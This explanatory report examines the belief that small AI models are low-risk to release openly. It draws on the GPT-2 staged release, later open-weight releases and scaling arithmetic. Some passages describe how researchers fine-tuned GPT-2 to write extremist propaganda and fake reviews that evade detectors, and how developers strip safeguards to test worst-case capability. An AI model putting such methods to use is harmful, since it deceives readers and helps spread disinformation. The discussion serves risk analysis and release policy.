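# The presumption that small AI models are low-risk to release openly

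## What does the presumption say about small models?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developer can keep it on company servers and let people use it from there, or publish it for anyone to download. In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages, starting with the smallest version. Since then, developers have often published their smaller models and held back the larger ones, reasoning that a smaller model can do less harm. This report calls the belief behind this practice "the presumption", meaning that a model's small size is by itself good reason to think its open release carries little risk.

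"Small" has no fixed meaning. A model of 1.5 billion parameters counted as large in 2019, but today "small" usually covers models of up to roughly 10 billion, which a laptop or phone can run.

### What size measures

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Most are weights, the strengths of the connections in the model's network, and people debating release use the two words almost interchangeably. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers now often train a model on trillions of tokens, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the model's predictions.

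A parameter count leaves out how much text went into adjusting the parameters. The usual estimate of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training, includes both:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in floating point operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N, bringing the total to 6N per token. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms, such as the extra compute for long inputs, but *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls it the common approximation.

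By this formula, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² operations. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²³, the same as training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues also measured what scale buys. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. With plenty of data, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. On the same curve, a hundredfold increase in size brings the loss down to about 70% of where it started. For models short of both parameters and data they fitted a single equation, with A, B, p and q as constants estimated from the experiments:

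L = [(A/N)^(p/q) + B/D]^q

Of two models trained on the same text, the larger has the lower loss because the term containing N is smaller. Training a model of fixed size on more text also lowers its loss, but with diminishing returns, because that term stays the same. The constants apply only to one dataset and one tokenizer, and a developer who finds better data or methods will have a different curve relating loss to model size and amount of text.

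### Families and the ways a model can change

Developers often train a model in several sizes, called variants, and publish them under one name as a model family. Google offers its Gemma 4 family in five sizes and describes models with more parameters as "generally more capable" but more expensive to run.

A finished model can also be used to make other models. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller dataset to change what it does, for example so that it drafts contracts or stops refusing harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines distillation as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". A developer can distil a large model that it keeps private into a small one that it publishes, which passes on some of the large model's ability.

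Parameter counts are harder to interpret for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. One Gemma 4 variant has 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for any given token. Speed depends on the active count, which is also the sensible N to use in 6ND. The machine must still hold all 26 billion parameters in memory.

Each parameter takes two bytes of memory when stored at 16 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Storing parameters at lower precision is called quantization, and it somewhat reduces the model's quality.

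| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4 GB | 1 GB |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB |
| 200 billion | 400 GB | 100 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 500 GB |

According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), running a model takes about a fifth more memory than its weights occupy. The paper's example is Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Its weights occupy 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and loading them requires at least $300,000 of specialised chips. By contrast, a distilled 8-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 runs on a personal computer. Fine-tuning a model needs far more memory than running it, although less demanding methods adjust only a small set of added numbers.

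### Open weights and API access

Bengio and colleagues place forms of access on a spectrum. Nobody outside the company can use the most closed models. People can use the next group through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are more open still. Most of these are not fully open source, because the developer keeps the training data and code private.

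The developer of an API-only model can watch for abuse, limit how much anyone uses the model and block accounts. It can also back up the model's trained refusals with other safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs. According to the NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, making the weights public lets people customise the model beyond anything its developer intended and run it on their own hardware, and the developer can no longer control or see how they use it. Running the model locally helps a hospital keep its records confidential, but it also means the developer can't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

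### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the presumption runs like this:

1. Within a family, the larger variants are more capable.
2. Potential for misuse rises with capability.
3. So a small variant is less dangerous than its larger sibling.
4. So it falls below the level at which a developer should withhold the weights.
5. That verdict carries over to the small variants of the next generation.

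The two premises are rough generalisations with decent support. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that size is "no longer a perfect measure" of capability or risk, but they still accept it as a proxy when the gap in size is large. Such gaps are common. Among the ten most downloaded text-generation models on the sharing site Hugging Face, they found some about 400 times the size of others. On misuse, Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make a model valuable also seem to make it dangerous.

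*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, gives the presumption further support. It cites evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous capability more when the model is larger. But it treats capability as only one of four factors that determine risk, alongside where the model runs, who can access it and how well society can absorb the harm. A small variant is less dangerous than its larger sibling only if the difference in capability outweighs any difference in reach, and a model that fits on a laptop reaches people whom a model in a data centre does not.

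Even if a small model is less dangerous than a larger version, that is only a comparison. A developer can support it without deciding how much danger is too much, by trying to remove both models' safeguards in the same ways, giving both the same tests, and checking which scores higher.

To determine whether the small variant falls below the level for withholding weights, the developer has to fix that level and measure the small variant against it. The sibling's score does not help. Tse and colleagues want the measurement to cover the most capability that a well-resourced adversary could extract by fine-tuning. They also want a lower threshold for withholding open weights than for restricting a model behind an API, where monitoring and limited access reduce some of the risk. Legal definitions sometimes use a parameter count instead of this kind of assessment. The NTIA gave models with fewer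 than 10 billion parameters as an example of what fell outside the class it was assessing.

The last step is a claim about later models, which test results from earlier ones cannot establish on their own. Evidence for it would be fresh tests of the new variants, or a record showing that models of a given size stay about equally dangerous from one generation to the next. Tse and colleagues tell developers to re-test whenever the training data, later training methods, architecture, tool use or form of release changes materially. A new generation will usually change several of these.

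Tse and colleagues' own advice has a weakness, though. They allow lighter checks for models "well below the frontier", meaning well below the most capable models of the day. That standard is also relative. If frontier models and small models both improve by twenty points, the small ones are as far below the frontier as before but considerably more dangerous. They partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the trend has shifted the right threshold.

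*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, raises the same worry. The researchers judged the models' marginal risk to be small, meaning that releasing them would add little to the harm people can already do. But they urged developers to consider absolute risk too, because risk could reach dangerous levels over a series of open releases even if no single release clearly raised it by much.

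### An invented family

A hypothetical developer has a family of AI models with 2, 20 and 200 billion parameters. The developer strips the safeguards from each model and scores how much help it gives with a dangerous task, on a scale from 0 to 100. Before testing, the developer decided to withhold the weights of any model that scores 50 or more.

| Generation | 2 billion | 20 billion | 200 billion |
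|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 40 | 70 |
| Second | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Third | 55 | 75 | 95 |

In every row, the smaller variant is less dangerous, so the presumption is always right about relative risk. In the first generation, it is also right about which variants to release, since the two smaller ones should be published and the largest withheld.

In the second generation, the 20-billion-parameter variant scores 60, which is over the line. One developer might release it because it is safer than the 200-billion variant, making the mistake at step 4 of treating a comparison between models as a measurement of the smaller model's risk. Another might release it because the previous 20-billion model was fine, which is the mistake at step 5. By the third generation, even the 2-billion variant is over the line, and at 4 bits it needs about 1 GB of memory.

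Scores could rise like this for ordinary reasons. If the developer used 2 trillion training tokens for the first generation and 20 trillion for the second, then the second-generation 20-billion-parameter model took 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the same as the first-generation 200-billion-parameter model. Equal compute does not guarantee equal ability, and Kaplan and colleagues found that a fixed compute budget went further on a larger model trained on less text. Distillation and better data favor the smaller model. The numbers in the table are made up, and it would be just as easy to invent a table in which the 2-billion-parameter variant stays at 15 forever, so testing is needed to find out which table real models resemble.

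### Why a mistaken verdict stands

According to Zhang, a developer that misjudges an API-only model can update the filters, revoke access or shut the system down, but loses all of these options once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues likewise describe open release as irreversible, whereas a closed model can be opened later. The two possible errors therefore have very different consequences. If a developer withholds a harmless model by mistake, it can release the model a month later and only that month's benefit is lost, but a dangerous model released by mistake remains available.

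In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the WizardLM-2 family of models. The smallest had 7 billion parameters, and the developers, posting as WizardLM, said it performed comparably to leading open models ten times its size. A few hours later Microsoft took the models down because the team had missed a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The missed test doesn't show that the models were harmful, and they may have been ordinary, but the withdrawal failed because several people had already copied them and reposted them on public sites.

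Bengio and colleagues consider removing copies from the main hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but not to determined ones, who can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one on disk. Some releases do not depend on a hosting site. The French company Mistral AI, for example, published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Developers also cannot force a repair onto existing copies, because each user decides whether to install it.

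Small models are likely to be the hardest to recall. The NTIA noted that size affects how well takedown requests work, because large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A data centre has an operator who can receive a legal demand. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter is a 3.5 GB file that fits on a memory stick, and its owner can run it offline at home.

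## Why did OpenAI release the small versions of GPT-2 first?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small AI lab, announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page in passable prose. But it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water, and only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar subjects such as Brexit.

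OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It instead published a much smaller version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size.

OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), explains that OpenAI released the small versions first because it worried most about misuse of the larger ones. Performance, including how reliably a model produces coherent text, tends to improve with size. This reasoning covers the first three steps of the presumption. The fourth step, from "less dangerous" to "safe enough to release", was a judgment call, because OpenAI did not name a level of ability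 above which it would refuse to publish.

### Four releases in nine months

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample output from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector for GPT-2 text |

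OpenAI's early posts label the three smaller versions 117M, 345M and 762M, but they are the same models.

In February OpenAI had not promised any further releases. It called its release decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and said it would discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it began using the term "staged release" for publishing a family of models gradually, pausing after each stage to study the models and the effects of releasing them. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and thought many others could already train something similar.

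Between releases, OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger versions. The standard agreement barred them from sharing the model and required them to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Two of the groups, at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, produced much of the evidence that OpenAI cited when it published the full model.

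Staged release lets a developer stop before publishing a larger model, but it can't take back the models already published. When OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version, it said that malicious use of it, or a worrying result from a partner, could change the plan to release the full model. But even months of watching people use the smaller versions will not reveal a dangerous ability that appears only in the largest one.

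### Did the larger versions write more convincing text?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain compared the three larger versions. OpenAI used each version to generate 300 news stories from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people per version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and gave each person one story. Each reader rated the story from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers converted the total into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

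The 355-million version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Three ratings of 1 to 4 add up to between 3 and 12, so one point on the final scale corresponds to one point on one of the three questions. The gap between the 355-million version and the full model is 0.84, less than one point on a single question.

Most of the gain came from the first doubling in size. The second doubling added only 0.19, which was not statistically significant, although Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more readers. OpenAI wrote that this small gain made it more inclined to release the full model. Anyone could already download the 774-million-parameter version, so the full model would give a propagandist little new.

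This argument about marginal risk gets easier to make with every release because each published model becomes the baseline for the next. The same study, from October 2019, found a much larger increase from 355 to 774 million parameters, but OpenAI had already published the 774-million version two months earlier. In August, OpenAI had relied on an earlier survey using hand-picked stories, in which 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In the post announcing the August release, OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

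Nineteen of the 200 readers gave the full model's stories perfect marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. This difference may matter more than the average, because a propagandist can generate a hundred stories and use the best one.

Kreps and McCain did not test the 124-million version, so we can't judge from their scores whether OpenAI was right to publish it straight away. All the stories came from a single prompt, and readers can find a story credible without changing their minds because of it. Kreps, McCain and Brundage reported in the peer-reviewed version of this work, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), that people largely could not distinguish GPT-2's text from human writing, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. Brundage worked for OpenAI, which had also supplied early access to the model.

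### Was the larger models' text harder to detect?

OpenAI trained a simple classifier to tell GPT-2's output from real web text by counting single words and pairs of words. Half the samples were real, so guessing would have scored 50%. The classifier scored 88% on text from the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters, and 74% on text from the largest. In those tests, the models picked each next word at random according to the probabilities they had calculated (temperature 1). When OpenAI limited the models to the 40 most likely words at each step, the classifier scored 97% on the smallest version and 93% on the largest.

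Text from larger models was harder to detect in both cases, but the setting mattered more than size. The largest model's text under the 40-word limit was easier to detect than the smallest model's text without it. The limit may have the opposite effect on human readers. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study in which people found text produced under such a limit harder to recognise as machine-written.

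In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues found a similar effect of size with Grover, a model they built both to write fake news and to detect it. Grover came in three versions, with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Their largest detector was 99.8% accurate when the smallest version had written the fakes, and 91.6% accurate when the largest had.

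By November OpenAI had a better detector that recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI did not consider this good enough to use alone, having estimated in August that an online platform would need about 99.9% to 99.99%. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine posts would flag 50,000 in every million.

### What could people do by fine-tuning the smallest version?

The comparisons so far left out fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can do.

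Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, who study terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, tested whether GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to write propaganda. They collected manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, and Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each collection. They then had each copy generate about 50 passages on the greatest danger facing the world. To check whether the passages matched the ideology, they compared the passages' most distinctive words with those of the sources and used software to group the passages by topic.

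The copies mostly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and the passages fell into clear ideological groups, though the white supremacist copy produced one attacking Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos presented anti-Christian arguments to rebut them. In a small test, Grover missed far more of the fine-tuned text than of ordinary GPT-2 output. But distinctive vocabulary is an imprecise measure of ideology, and nobody had yet tested whether the passages would persuade or recruit anyone. The researchers also did not compare model sizes, so the experiment showed that fine-tuning could adapt GPT-2 to propaganda, but not how large the model had to be.

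A study of fake shopping reviews fits the presumption less well. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) used the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released immediately. OpenAI had not published its training code, so the team used a version that another programmer had posted online. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 3.6 million Amazon reviews, which took two weeks, and another on 560,000 Yelp reviews, which took five days. They then gave each copy real reviews and had it generate new ones in response. About two thirds of the new reviews matched the original's positive or negative tone, and the team used a second freely available model to filter out the rest.

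Eighty volunteers tried to pick the one real review from a set of four, each cut to its first three sentences. When the fine-tuned model wrote the fakes, they picked correctly 25.9% of the time for Amazon reviews and 28.3% for Yelp reviews, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also rated the fake Amazon reviews as slightly more fluent than the real ones (3.23 against 2.95 out of 5), but rated the real Yelp reviews as more fluent than the fakes.

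Software detected the fake reviews better than people did, but not reliably. When OpenAI's own detector was set to make both kinds of error at the same rate, it missed 23.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 23.5% of the real reviews. It had been about 95% accurate on unmodified text from a model twelve times larger, though the two tests are not strictly comparable, because the reviews averaged 94 words and detectors are less accurate on short text. Solaiman and colleagues quoted a top detection accuracy of 97% from this research, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. In the later version, the detectors' overall error rates range from 22.5% to 40.7%.

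People could produce convincing fake reviews before GPT-2. *Stay On-Topic* (2018) had shown that a translation model could write restaurant reviews that deceived experienced, tech-savvy users. Adelani and colleagues also tested an older kind of model, and its fake Amazon reviews were just as hard to spot. They argued that GPT-2 made this possible with less skill. Earlier methods needed an expert to train a model for the topic and clean up its output, while their method combined models and code that anyone could download.

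They did not run the same test on a larger GPT-2, which might well write better reviews. But the volunteers were already close to guessing, so a larger model had little room to improve on the result. The larger versions' main advantage was staying coherent over longer passages, which matters little in a three-sentence review. The small model could therefore be good enough for this misuse, even though it was less capable than the larger versions.

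Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to compare the misusability of two language models with different strengths, "especially when accounting for fine-tuning". They suggested measuring how much time and expertise someone needs to produce a given amount of text of a given quality, with and without the model. They gave the example of Grover, which wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2, while GPT-2's broader training might make it easier to misuse in other ways. Parameter counts would not distinguish the two models, since their largest versions were the same size. If nobody knew how to make these comparisons, ranking the GPT-2 versions by size was only a reasonable first guess about their danger.

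### What did the absence of misuse show?

Throughout the nine months, OpenAI monitored public websites and anonymous forums whose users had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, including a few explicit plans, but this had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI found no sign that they had written any code. In November it reported that it had still seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

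This is decent evidence about amateurs who organise in public. They had the smaller versions for months and, as far as OpenAI could see, did little with them. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than they had thought.

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see all misuse of GPT-2. State-backed groups and sophisticated criminals don't discuss their plans on public forums, and OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to countering them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Fake reviews would also be easy to miss. A seller who fine-tuned the smallest version and posted the results on a shopping site would have no reason to mention it on a forum, and neither readers nor detectors could reliably identify the reviews as fake.

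The record also doesn't show that small size kept people from misusing the models. OpenAI saw no misuse of the 774-million-parameter version either, although it had been public for only about three months. If misuse was equally absent at 124, 355 and 774 million parameters, it is more likely that none of the models was yet much use to a spammer. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of getting a model to write convincing messages consistently without a person checking them. They expected this to become easier as tools improved, and pointed out that an easy interface could let people with no technical skill misuse the models.

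### Replication, critics and OpenAI's reply

Withholding a model protects people only until someone else builds a similar one. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) estimated that training a copy in a month would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps double that with trial and error. Zellers and colleagues trained the largest Grover model, which had the same architecture and size as GPT-2, for about $25,000, plus $10,000 to gather the data. These costs would deter most individuals, but not a company or a government.

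By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs that month, partly to show that it could be done. The public therefore had a model much like the full GPT-2 about three months before OpenAI released the original.

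In February, OpenAI had acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work. It claimed only that its approach would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications. That time lasted roughly from February to August. No one knows whether people would have done harm with the full model in those months, but the lack of visible misuse later gives some reason to doubt it.

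Many researchers thought the caution was exaggerated, and some called it a publicity stunt. Within a week, Hugh Zhang published an essay in The Gradient's *Perspectives* section asking OpenAI to open-source the model. Eric Zelikman argued in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, also in The Gradient, that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to consider how people might misuse the models they released.

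MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported criticism of the staged release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was not very useful for work that others could replicate so easily, though it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own output.

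Zellers and colleagues had evidence for Cohen's view. Their largest Grover model caught fakes from its own generator 92% of the time, compared with 71% for their smallest. These results suggest that a developer that publishes only the small version leaves defenders with a weak detector against anyone who trains a large model. OpenAI's later results weaken this argument, though. Its best detector was built from RoBERTa, a model not designed to generate text, and outperformed detectors of equal size built from GPT-2. The detector needed only text samples from GPT-2, which OpenAI had published for all four versions in May. Solaiman and colleagues also replied that releasing a generator helps attackers, and that the defences were far from impenetrable.

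OpenAI mainly defended the staged release as a precedent. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that AI developers would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because few existed. This explains why the company continued after the practical case had weakened. By November other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was completing the staged release to give the field a full test case. This defence justifies the procedure without showing that GPT-2 was dangerous enough to need it. Developers who follow a precedent set with a fairly harmless model can learn to release models in order of size without learning when to stop.

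### Other developers follow

Several developers held back their larger models in the same year. The company Hugging Face released a demonstration chatbot based on GPT-2 but kept its larger model private. The Grover team at first limited the largest version to researchers, despite arguing that strong generators helped defenders. They later released it to everyone, explaining on GitHub that they saw little harm in doing so because several months had passed and other large models were already public. OpenAI's last step had also depended on what others had published.

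In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) suggested making smaller models part of a formal review before release. Researchers would submit a potentially dangerous model to an online repository, where others could study the code from a smaller model. Reviewers could then vote on whether to publish the trained weights. He admitted that the idea had unresolved problems.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, relied on size most directly. It released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator HAIM, which it described as equivalent in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. The comparison implies that a size considered safe for one developer's model is also safe for another's. But HAIM was a different system, which AI21 presented as a step towards more controllable text, and controllability could make a generator more useful to a propagandist.

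Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report, later moved to Hugging Face and surveyed how developers had released their models between 2018 and 2022. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) lists staged release as one option among several and notes that it has no standard timetable. Staged release can also fail, as it did when someone leaked the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, 12 days after the company first offered it on hosted servers only.

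She found that developers had restricted language models more often since GPT-2, but that models with fewer than six billion parameters had generally remained relatively open. She thought the greater risks of larger models might explain this, though large companies had also built many of them and could keep them closed. A model with six billion parameters is four times the size of the one OpenAI considered too risky to publish in February 2019.

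## What reasons have developers given since for opening small models?

OpenAI said it published the small GPT-2 models first because it worried less about them. Later developers have seldom given that reason. They have said that researchers need models to study, that people should be able to run AI on their own machines, or that similar models are already public. Some announcements barely discuss misuse. When developers mention small size, they often present it as a selling point.

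| Release | Parameters | Main reasons the developer gave |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | Research, including work on toxicity and bias |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | An open alternative to closed models |
| Gemma 4, 2026 | About 2 to 31 billion | Wide access and use on people's own hardware |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | 30 billion | Local use; weaker than Meta's larger model; no clear advance on public models |
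| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | 816 billion | Wide access; met Meta's own thresholds for release |

### Research, and an alternative to closed models

Meta released all four sizes of the first LLaMA models for research only. Its researchers wrote in *LLaMA* (2023) that they hoped the release would speed up the development of language models and help others make them more robust, less toxic and less biased.

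The developers' own results would have made it hard to argue that the models were too weak to matter. They reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, a model more than ten times larger that OpenAI offered only through an API. They had also found that fine-tuning the models to follow instructions gave promising results, so they knew that other people could improve the models.

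The need for research is a good reason to give researchers access to a model, but a weaker reason to release it to everyone, because a developer can share it with researchers under an agreement, as OpenAI did with four groups in 2019. Toxicity and bias are also mostly faults that appear in ordinary use, so studying them is worthwhile but doesn't tell us whether a fraudster would find the model useful.

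With Llama 2, Meta dropped the restriction to research and allowed much broader use. It described the models as an "open-weights alternative" to closed ones, according to the survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025). This reason applies most to the largest variant, since the best substitute for a strong closed model is another strong model. Meta was not following the presumption during these years, as it published the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and later the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", as Fortune (2025) reported.

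### Microsoft's argument from training data

Microsoft's Phi-1.5, from September 2023, has 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the full GPT-2. It is a base model, which means it continues whatever text it receives and has had no further training to follow instructions or refuse requests. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports how it responded to 86 prompts that Microsoft's researchers wrote to draw out toxic text, such as an unfinished sentence explaining why a group of people is inferior. Phi-1.5 passed on 47 prompts, failed on 34, and did not seem to understand another four.

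Phi-1.5's developers thought it was less toxic than models trained only on internet text, and they credited its training data, much of which was synthetic, textbook-like text. In their example, Falcon-7B, a larger model, completed a prompt with a plan to "try to kill all of them", while Phi-1.5 continued the same prompt in the style of a textbook.

Falcon-7B and Phi-1.5 differ in both size and training data, so this pair of answers can't show which of the two made Phi-1.5 less toxic. The cause matters for release decisions. If it was mild training data, another model of the same size trained on web text would not have the same advantage, and someone could make Phi-1.5 more toxic by fine-tuning it. Phi-1.5 also failed on about 40% of the prompts, so its advantage was limited.

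### Google's case for wide access

In its launch post, *Gemma 4*, Google mainly talked about access. It said it had chosen the sizes so that people could run and fine-tune the models on hardware ranging from Android phones to workstations. It pointed to a Bulgarian language model that the institute INSAIT had built from Gemma, and to work with Yale University on new approaches to cancer therapy. Developers had downloaded earlier Gemma models over 400 million times. Google also promised users control over their own data and infrastructure.

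None of this addresses how dangerous the models are. The post's safety assurance is that they go through the same "infrastructure security protocols" as Google's closed models. Good security can stop someone from tampering with a model before publication, but it doesn't limit what people do with a copy afterwards.

Google had advertised "frontier-level capabilities" and said that Gemma 4 beat models 20 times its size, so it could not easily have called the models weak. A chart in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* shows the 31-billion-parameter version scoring 1451 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scoring 1450. Google used the chart to show how efficient Gemma 4 was, but could have used it to argue that the model added little to what was already public.

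Google publishes its Gemma models and keeps its Gemini models closed. This still looks like the presumption that small models are low-risk, but it also has an ordinary commercial explanation. Google says that the open models "complement" Gemini, and a company can give away a model that runs on a laptop while charging for one that needs a data centre. Observers might therefore infer a judgment about risk that the developer never made.

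### Muse Glimmer and its larger sibling

Meta later became more cautious. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune, and the company later kept Muse Spark, a large new model, closed. On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which it had distilled from Spark. Glimmer has 29.6 billion parameters, about three times the usual upper limit for a small model. Stored at about 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 16.8 GB and runs on a single consumer graphics card.

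In an announcement carried by IT-Online, Meta said that most AI systems still depended on the cloud and a network connection. It said Glimmer would let people run agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, on their own computers.

Zuckerberg added a political argument on the same day in *The Future is for Everyone*. He described "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and wanted to distribute very powerful AI widely instead of leaving it to a few institutions. He wrote that it would be "a mistake to restrict" open source (quoted in Fox Business, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). He also wanted American open models to catch up with Chinese ones, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Meta launches new AI model, champions open-weight push* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that Meta was trying to reassure investors and stand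 out from rivals that keep their best models closed.

The argument about power gives little reason to open small models. A person running a 30-billion-parameter model on a home computer does little to offset the power of a company running a far stronger one. The same reasoning favours opening the strongest model available.

Meta made its case about risk in *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card that describes Glimmer and its tests. It wrote that Glimmer falls outside its definition of "Frontier AI" because the model is "generally less capable than Muse Spark". Of the developers discussed here, Meta came closest to stating the presumption, though it compared capability rather than parameter counts. Its standard is relative, like Tse and colleagues' lighter checks for models well below the frontier, so a future Glimmer could match today's Spark and still fall outside the definition.

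Meta assessed Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence". It rated the risk as moderate or lower for both cyberattacks and loss of human control. It inferred these ratings from Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same rating in both areas. Glimmer was broadly weaker, so its risk should be no higher. This is better reasoning than assuming a model is safe enough because it is less dangerous than a related model, since Meta had already rated Spark. But it holds only if Glimmer is weaker at the particular skills that matter, and if Spark's rating still applies to a model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

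In August, Meta gave the same ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control to the model it published and the one it kept closed.

On 15 October Meta published a version of Spark too. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. Running it requires two high-end Apple desktops with up to 512 GB of memory each. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because of the open release, and that the model had met the thresholds for release in the company's framework. Meta made this assessment for a model about 27 times the size of Glimmer, whereas developers who rely on the presumption skip it for small models.

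Meta released the smaller model first, but it had announced both releases on 10 August, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. The company still keeps its stronger Muse Wonder models on its own servers, as the Arabic-language news site عرب 48 reported in *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Meta therefore still publishes only its weaker models, but a model's size is now a poor guide to whether Meta will publish it.

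### How the marginal-risk argument works

For chemical and biological weapons, Meta did not infer Glimmer's rating from Spark's. It ran tests and compared the results with those of models that anyone could already download: Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and Kimi K3, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot. These are some of the scores:

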